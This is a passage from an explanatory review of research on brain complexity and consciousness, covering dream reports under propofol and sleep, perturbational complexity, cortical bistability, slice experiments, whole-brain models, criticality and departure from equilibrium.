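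The reports may be wrong in either direction. A person who forgets a dream is wrongly counted in the "no experience" group, which makes any real difference in complexity harder to detect. But forgetting cannot explain why people whose brain signals had low complexity describe dreams. To dismiss those reports, critics would have to argue that a confused person sincerely described something that did not happen, which is called confabulation, or that the dream began only as the person was waking up.

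To guard against confabulation, Bajwa and colleagues repeatedly told volunteers that a report of no experience was just as useful. After each awakening, they also asked them to repeat five words and to name the countries of some real and invented cities. The volunteers could repeat the words and rarely named a country for an invented city. This suggests that they were not inventing answers freely, but it cannot show when a dream took place. A loud voice and a hard squeeze might start a short dream in the seconds before someone can speak. In sleep, the program predicted reports before the awakening, which counts against this explanation, but no one has made such predictions under propofol.

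Timing could also hide a real link with PCI. The propofol study averaged responses over about ten minutes, and the last pulse came a minute before the awakening. In sleep, Nieminen and colleagues could no longer find a difference two minutes before people woke. This is a good reason to discount the propofol study's PCI comparison, but it doesn't explain the Lempel-Ziv results, because those recordings covered the last minute before awakening under propofol and the last half-minute in N2.

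Poor timing can explain why PCI did not differ, and small samples can explain why Lempel-Ziv complexity did not differ under propofol. The N2 results are the hardest to dismiss, and they suggest that Lempel-Ziv complexity mostly follows the depth of sleep.

### When the benchmark labels are wrong

Researchers originally judged complexity measures by how well they separated wakefulness from N3 and anaesthesia. If many people in N3 or on propofol are having experiences, some recordings are wrongly labelled "unconscious", and a measure that matches every label is classifying some conscious people as unconscious.

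Suppose we label 100 recordings from wakefulness as conscious and 100 from N3 as unconscious. By the database's figures, about 59 of the N3 recordings would come from people who were having an experience. A device that detected only wakefulness would match all 200 labels. A device that detected experience perfectly would classify those 59 recordings as conscious, so it would match only 141 labels, or about 71%. The wakefulness detector would therefore score higher on this benchmark, even though it is the worse measure of consciousness.

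Labelling recordings by what people reported, as Casarotto and colleagues did when they set the PCI cut-off of 0.31, reduces the problem. But leaving out everyone in N3 or on propofol who reports a dream would remove the cases that matter most, because measures of arousal and of experience give different results only when arousal and experience change separately. A better benchmark would include many low-arousal recordings followed by a report of experience, and would count it as an error if the measure classed them as unconscious.

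Rejecting dream reports because complexity was low would also be circular. If a researcher argues that a volunteer on propofol must have confabulated because nobody with such a low PCI could have been conscious, the researcher is assuming the link that the awakening was meant to test. Independent evidence of confabulation, such as a failed memory test, would be a legitimate reason to discard the report.

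Bajwa and colleagues conclude that we should stop calling states unconscious just because their complexity is low. This is reasonable even though their comparison was inconclusive, because the conclusion depends on how often people reported an experience.

### Whether consciousness comes in levels

The idea that an experience can be degraded raises the philosophical question of whether consciousness comes in levels. Scientists often speak as if it does, with alert wakefulness at the top, sedation and light sleep lower down, and coma at the bottom. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen challenged this view in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016).

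They argue first that being conscious means having a subjective point of view, which a creature either has or lacks. Someone can be conscious of more things than another person without being more conscious. A sighted person has visual experiences that a blind person lacks, for example, but it would be odd to call the blind person less conscious. They also argue that states of consciousness differ in several respects, so we can't arrange them all in a single order. These states differ, for instance, in which contents can enter experience and in how far a person can use those contents to reason and act. A dream can be richer in imagery than a drowsy waking moment and yet leave the dreamer much less able to reason.

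Bayne, Hohwy and Owen therefore prefer to describe each state by its position on several dimensions. Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard replied in *Multidimensional Models of Degrees and Levels of Consciousness* (2016) that this approach can still allow for degrees and levels. If one state were lower than another on every dimension, it would be natural to call it a lower level. Two states couldn't be ranked this way if each were higher than the other on some dimension.

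The philosopher Andrew Lee defends the idea of degrees of consciousness more directly in *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023). He argues that the standard objections fail and that whether consciousness has degrees depends on which theory of it is correct. Integrated information theory, for example, assigns every conscious system an amount of integrated information (Φ), so it can easily accommodate degrees. Someone who accepts that Φ comes in amounts but denies that a system with more Φ is more conscious would have to reject the theory's account of what consciousness is.

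If consciousness means having any experience at all, Bayne, Hohwy and Owen are right that a faint dream counts fully as consciousness. An intermediate PCI score then cannot mean that someone is half conscious. It could mean that the person's experience is less rich, that it comes and goes, or that the score does not depend on experience.

A single complexity score could track the richness of experience only if vividness, diversity and other features of experience tended to rise and fall together, or if the score tracked just one of them. Researchers can check this by asking people to rate each feature separately after every awakening, as Aamodt and colleagues did for vividness and diversity. To do the same with PCI, they would need a version of PCI that works with the few pulses available in the last half-minute before an awakening.

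## Cell recordings, brain slices and computer models of why complexity falls

The leading explanation for the loss of complexity in deep sleep is that cortical neurons fall silent soon after something excites them. Physiologists call this tendency bistability, because the neurons switch between an active state, in which they fire much as they do in wakefulness, and a silent one, the off-period. Sanchez-Vives, Manasanch and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states*, review the likely causes. After a pulse to the sleeping cortex, events probably run as follows:

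1. The pulse makes neurons fire, and they excite neurons in other areas.
2. As these neurons fire, sodium and calcium build up inside them and open channels that let potassium out.
3. The loss of potassium makes the inside of each neuron more negative, and it stops firing. The stronger the first burst, the deeper the silence.
4. The neurons start firing again because of chance events, such as the spontaneous release of a transmitter.
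5. The new activity no longer depends on the pulse, so it differs from one pulse to the next. Averaging removes it, and PCI stops growing.

In wakefulness, acetylcholine and noradrenaline suppress the potassium currents, so the chain of cause and effect between neurons can continue. These currents are probably not the only cause of the off-period, when neurons fall silent. Synapses may also weaken with use, the thalamus may send less excitation, and a slow form of inhibition can prolong the silence.

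Bistability also seems to be specific to NREM sleep. *Cortical activity upon awakening from sleep reveals consistent spatio-temporal gradients* describes the cortex in REM sleep as not intrinsically bistable, which fits the recovery of complexity in that stage.

### Electrical pulses in the sleeping cortex

*Bistability breaks-off deterministic responses to intracortical stimulation during non-REM sleep* (Pigorini, Sarasso and colleagues, 2015) tested this explanation in eight patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside the brain. The researchers sent 30 brief pulses through one pair of contacts while each patient was awake and another 30 during N3, and recorded from the other contacts. The number of contacts that responded did not differ significantly between the two states, so the pulse could still reach distant areas in N3.

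In wakefulness, the pulse set off a series of waves that lasted about half a second. In N3, a sharp peak at 10 to 50 milliseconds was followed by a large slow wave that peaked at about 200 milliseconds. During this wave, activity above 20 cycles a second fell, the usual sign of an off-period in recordings that cannot pick out single neurons. The fast activity then returned to about its waking level.

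To find out whether the returning activity still depended on the pulse, the researchers calculated the phase-locking factor. For each pulse, the signal's phase at a given moment can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, and the factor is the length of the average arrow. It is 1 if all the arrows point the same way, 0.71 if half of them are a quarter of a cycle ahead of the rest, and close to 0 if they point in random directions.

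Phase locking lasted about 500 milliseconds in wakefulness but only about 200 in N3. In every patient, contacts that fell silent earlier also lost phase locking earlier. The cortex became active again after the silence, but the pulse no longer determined its activity.

Spontaneous off-periods alone might not have this effect, because they are often local and cortical neurons can spend most of deep sleep in the active state. The pulses set off silences even when the background activity looked like that of wakefulness, so how neurons react to an input matters more than how often they fall silent on their own.

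Contacts next to the stimulated site complicate this account, because they fell silent in wakefulness too, yet phase locking there lasted the full half-second. Pigorini and colleagues suggest that signals from distant, still-active areas restored it. If so, a local silence has little effect as long as the rest of the network keeps responding.

The clinical procedure did not allow the researchers to wake the patients and ask what they had experienced. They relied instead on earlier evidence that people report the least experience from the first N3 of the night, so the experiment explains how complexity falls in N3 but does not show whether these patients lacked experience. The link with experience comes mainly from *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, which found that a larger slow wave and shorter phase locking preceded reports of no experience within NREM sleep.

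### Off-periods that only a pulse reveals

The same mechanism may operate in brain-injured patients who are awake. Rosanova and colleagues found that magnetic pulses triggered off-periods in all their unresponsive patients, including those with few spontaneous slow waves.

*Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity* shows how this can happen in a simulation whose neurons adapt, meaning that they become harder to excite the more they have fired. A two-millisecond pulse never caused an off-period when adaptation was weak and always did when it was strong. At an intermediate level, spontaneous activity looked as irregular as in the wake-like simulation, but a pulse still silenced the neurons. An ordinary EEG could therefore miss bistability that TMS-EEG would reveal.

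### Rodents under anaesthesia

*State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar experiments in rodents. In rats, Arena and colleagues (2021) found that anaesthesia shortened the phase-locked response within a single cortical area. In mice, Hönigsperger and colleagues (2024) recorded from the layers of one cortical area and from the surface of several others. The response lasted and spread only in wakefulness, and its complexity was similar within the one area and across the cortex. Complexity can therefore fall within a small piece of cortex, and a break in long-range connections need not be the cause.

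Dasilva and colleagues (2021) compared three depths of anaesthesia in mice. The response to a pulse was more complex under light than under deep anaesthesia, although the differences between neighbouring depths were not significant. The complexity of spontaneous activity did not differ significantly between depths.

Responses to touch can behave differently. When Montagni and colleagues puffed air at mice's whiskers, the response was brief and local in awake animals. Under a low dose of isoflurane it was widespread and sustained, but it shrank again at higher doses. This is another reason not to use the spread of a response as a substitute for its complexity.

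### Slices of living cortex

Cortical neurons can produce off-periods without the rest of the brain. A slice of cortex kept alive in a dish has slow oscillations much like those of deep sleep. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (Colombi, Nieus and colleagues, 2021) describes similar slow, synchronised firing even in cultures of neurons that had lost their original connections. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues call the slow oscillation the default activity of the cortical network.

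In *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks*, D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues (2017) tested whether reducing bistability raises complexity, using 0.4-millimetre-thick slices of ferret visual cortex. They gave each slice 15 electrical pulses, recorded the firing at 16 points, and calculated a version of PCI adapted to these recordings.

Some slices received noradrenaline and carbachol, which imitates acetylcholine, to reproduce the chemistry of wakefulness. Others received kainate, which excites neurons but has little effect on the potassium channels. The table compares firing and its irregularity in these slices with those in untreated slices. The comparison of firing uses only the untreated slices' active periods.

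| Condition | Slices | Firing | Irregularity | Slice PCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, with slow oscillations | 29 | 1 | 1 | 0.103 |
| Noradrenaline and carbachol | 14 | 1.48 | 1.39 | 0.184 |
| Kainate | 15 | 2.56 | 1.71 | 0.117 |

Kainate increased firing and irregularity the most, but slice PCI did not differ significantly from that of untreated slices. The arousal drugs had a smaller effect on firing but raised slice PCI by almost 80%. In untreated slices, phase locking ended and slice PCI stopped growing after a quarter of a second, about when the silence began. These results support the proposed mechanism and show that spontaneous activity can become more varied without making responses much more complex.

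Excitability still matters to some extent. In slices from the prefrontal, motor and somatosensory cortex, kainate raised complexity, though less than the arousal drugs did. Inhibition matters too. *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity* reports that blocking fast inhibition lowered complexity in both sleep-like and wake-like slices, while blocking slow inhibition lowered it only in sleep-like ones. In a simulation that Destexhe and colleagues describe, too little inhibition made neurons fire in step, and too much stopped the effects of the pulse from spreading. Excess inhibition may help explain why responses stay local under propofol, which strengthens inhibition.

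#### Complex responses without experience

A few square millimetres of ferret cortex in a dish are almost certainly not conscious, yet their responses can become much more complex. Either complexity is not sufficient for consciousness, or PCI indicates consciousness only in an intact brain.

D'Andola and colleagues say that slice PCI has no relevance for consciousness, because researchers calibrated the human index against people's reports and cannot do the same for a slice. The slice version also covers two seconds of firing at 16 points, so we cannot compare a slice score of 0.184 with the human cut-off of 0.31.

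This view is reasonable for a doctor, just as a thermometer is useful for detecting fever even though a reading of 39 degrees would not mean fever in an object. It is less satisfactory for a theory of consciousness, which must then explain what the intact brain adds. One candidate is the brain's larger size. PCI divides by the size of the recording, so a small network can in principle score as high as a large one, although it can enter far fewer states.

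The two views are compatible. If complex responses indicate consciousness only in an intact brain, they are not sufficient for it. A supporter of integrated information theory could avoid this conclusion by accepting that the slice has a very small amount of experience.

The slice results also add to the suspicion that complexity follows the chemistry of arousal. Pal and colleagues used carbachol to raise EEG complexity in anaesthetised rats, some of which stayed motionless. The slice experiment suggests that carbachol can act directly on the cortex, without first waking the animal.

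### Whole-brain models

A slice cannot show what happens when many areas interact, so modellers simulate brain regions and connect them according to maps of the brain's fibres. Destexhe and colleagues describe models in which each region contains excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Strengthening adaptation in these models produces slow waves and lowers PCI.

Imitating anaesthetics in the model, by strengthening the action of GABA or blocking NMDA receptors, has the same effect. The NMDA result fits xenon but not ketamine, which blocks the same receptors but left PCI high in volunteers. The model must therefore lack something that distinguishes the two drugs.

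In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues used a simpler model to connect responses to pulses with spontaneous activity. Each of its 84 regions could be active or quiet, and a single number, the global coupling, set how strongly they influenced one another. The regions acted almost independently when coupling was weak, while strong coupling kept most of them active and the overall pattern hardly changed. At an intermediate coupling of about 0.55, groups of regions switched on together in bursts of many sizes. A simulated pulse could increase the complexity of the activity fivefold near this value but had little effect far from it.

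Spontaneous activity was also most "fluid" near this value. To calculate fluidity, the researchers measured the correlations between regions in each short stretch of time, compared every stretch with every other, and took the variance of these comparisons. The variance is 0 if the pattern of correlations never changes, because every comparison gives 1, and close to 0 if every stretch has a new and unrelated pattern, because every comparison gives about 0. Fluidity is high when patterns change but also return. For example, a brain that spends half its time in each of two unrelated patterns has a variance of about 0.25, because half the comparisons give 1 and half give 0.

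The simulation probably exaggerates the peak in the response to pulses. The researchers kept the highest score at each setting, but they made 140 attempts per stimulated region near the peak and only 6 elsewhere, and the best of 140 will usually be higher than the best of 6. They also measured complexity over ten seconds, whereas PCI in people covers less than half a second.

#### Fluidity and repertoire on three drugs

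Breyton and colleagues then analysed the spontaneous EEG of 15 volunteers from the experiment with propofol, xenon and ketamine. Both fluidity and PCI perfectly separated wakefulness and ketamine, when people reported experiences, from propofol and xenon, when they did not. Fluidity was less consistent within individuals, since one of the five people given ketamine had higher fluidity when anaesthetised than when awake.

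To measure the size of the repertoire, the researchers looked for bursts in which at least one electrode's signal rose more than three standard deviations above its average, and counted the distinct combinations of electrodes that took part. All 15 people had a smaller repertoire under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, including the five who had vivid dreams on ketamine. Unlike fluidity, which varied with reported experience, repertoire size therefore varied with the presence of a drug, or with responsiveness.

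This is a problem for the simplest version of the repertoire view. Its supporters could reply that bursts at scalp electrodes are too crude a way to count states. They could also say that dreamers have a narrower range of experiences than people who are awake, but then repertoire size would reflect what a person experiences and could not show whether they experience anything.

### Activity near a critical point

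The middle setting in this model resembles a critical point, a boundary between two kinds of behaviour. One such boundary depends on the branching ratio, the average number of sites that each active site activates next. With a ratio of 0.9, 100 active sites fall to about 35 after ten steps, and with a ratio of 1.1 they grow to about 259. With a ratio of 1, activity neither dies out nor keeps growing, and bursts of many sizes occur.

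Toker and colleagues (2022) proposed that waking activity lies near another boundary, between stability and chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until the system becomes unpredictable. They reported that slow cortical rhythms are close to this boundary in wakefulness and move away from it in anaesthesia and generalised seizures.

Maschke and colleagues (2024) examined both boundaries in volunteers given propofol, xenon or ketamine. Brain activity moved away from both boundaries when people had no experience to report, and the researchers could predict a person's PCI from the spontaneous EEG. This fits the models, in which pulses have their most varied effects near a boundary.

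A brain may be near one critical boundary and far from another, so each study needs to define "critical" precisely. Breyton and colleagues found a time step at which the branching ratio was 1 in all their recordings, including those made under propofol and xenon. Because they chose the time step to produce this ratio, the result does not test criticality, but it does show that a branching ratio of 1 is not by itself a sign of consciousness.

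### Whether anaesthesia makes activity more stable

If waking brain activity lies near the edge of instability, anaesthesia could make it either more or less stable. Solovey and colleagues (2015) concluded from recordings of the cortex in monkeys that activity becomes more stable under anaesthesia, while Eisen and colleagues (2024), also studying monkeys, concluded that propofol makes it less stable.

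In both studies, activity is stable if disturbances fade quickly. Suppose the size of a disturbance is multiplied by a number *a* at each step. The disturbance halves in about 7 steps if *a* is 0.9 and in about 69 steps if *a* is 0.99, and it grows if *a* is above 1. A recording from many sites contains many patterns of activity, each with its own value of *a*. Researchers estimate these values by fitting equations that predict activity at each moment from earlier activity.

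Solovey and colleagues found fewer patterns close to the edge of instability when the animals were anaesthetised. Eisen and colleagues used a longer stretch of the past for each prediction, which helps make up for activity the electrodes miss. They estimated that the patterns instead moved closer to the edge under anaesthesia, so disturbances would take longer to fade.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In fMRI studies, "stable" can mean that the brain stays in one pattern for a long time, which is compatible with either result. But Solovey and Eisen both use it to mean that disturbances fade, so their results still conflict. Perhaps their methods emphasise different patterns. Slow waves might make a few slow patterns last longer while many faster ones fade sooner. The number of patterns near the edge of instability would then fall even as the slowest became less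 stable. Applying both methods to the same recordings and separating slow patterns from fast ones could test this. The loss of predictability in the six-species study does not resolve the disagreement, because either instability or noise could cause it.

Both methods rely on linear equations, so off-periods are a problem for them. In a linear system, doubling the strength of a pulse doubles its effect, but in a bistable cortex a strong pulse can switch the activity off. A single number for stability may not describe the response in N3 well, because the effects of a pulse end sooner, which suggests greater stability, but the first wave is larger, which suggests less.

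### Departure from equilibrium

Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, compared PCI with how far spontaneous activity is from equilibrium. They used the fluctuation-dissipation theorem from physics. If a system is in equilibrium, the theorem lets us predict its response to a small push from how it moves when left alone. For example, a particle on a weak spring in warm water jiggles widely, and a steady push also moves it a long way. On a stiff spring, both movements are small.

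The rule can fail when influence runs mainly in one direction. Suppose regions A and B are equally noisy and any connection between them has a strength of 0.5. In the units used here, the two quantities in the table are equal at equilibrium.

| Connection | Variance of B's spontaneous activity | Shift in B after a steady push of 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B affect each other equally | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
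| Only A affects B | 1.13 | 1 | 0.13 |

In the last row, B picks up A's noise and so fluctuates more. But pushing B does not affect A, so B responds as if it were alone. The difference between B's fluctuations and its response measures how badly the equilibrium rule fails.

Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues fitted a model with such unequal influences to spontaneous recordings, using delays between signals to estimate the direction of influence. They calculated how badly the rule failed in each region, averaged the results, and compared the average with the PCI from real pulses given to the same subjects. They did not measure heat or energy use, despite the paper's title.

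| Subjects | Conditions | Rank correlation with PCI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mice | Three depths of isoflurane | 0.68 |
| 15 healthy people | Awake, then on xenon, propofol or ketamine | 0.84 |
| 17 brain-injured patients | Vegetative or minimally conscious | 0.60 |

In the healthy volunteers, the departure from equilibrium was large in wakefulness and on ketamine and small on xenon and propofol, with no overlap. Like PCI, it therefore does not simply follow responsiveness. But only five people received each drug, and as in the PCI experiment, the measure could reflect a difference between the drugs.

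Much of the correlation of 0.84 could also come from the difference between recordings with and without reported experience. Both measures rank all 20 recordings with reported experience above all 10 without, which alone would give a correlation of about 0.67, even if the measures were unrelated within each group. The same calculation for the patients gives about 0.6, as high as the correlation the researchers found. The patient data therefore show that both measures separate the diagnoses, but provide little evidence of any closer link. One strength is that the researchers analysed the patients' spontaneous recordings without knowing their diagnoses or PCI.

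The mouse data provide some evidence of a closer link, because the association remained statistically significant, though only narrowly (p = 0.037), after the researchers allowed for the depth of anaesthesia. However, none of the mice was awake, and departure from equilibrium was closely related to the frequency of their slow oscillations. Measuring it may therefore be another way of detecting the slow waves that accompany off-periods.

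A large departure from equilibrium means only that the simple equilibrium rule would predict the brain's response wrongly. Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a conscious brain's response can no longer be predicted from its spontaneous activity, since their own model estimates the response from that activity.

Breyton et al. and Maschke et al. had apparently analysed EEG from these same 15 volunteers, so the evidence that fluidity, criticality and departure from equilibrium agree with PCI comes largely from one small experiment.
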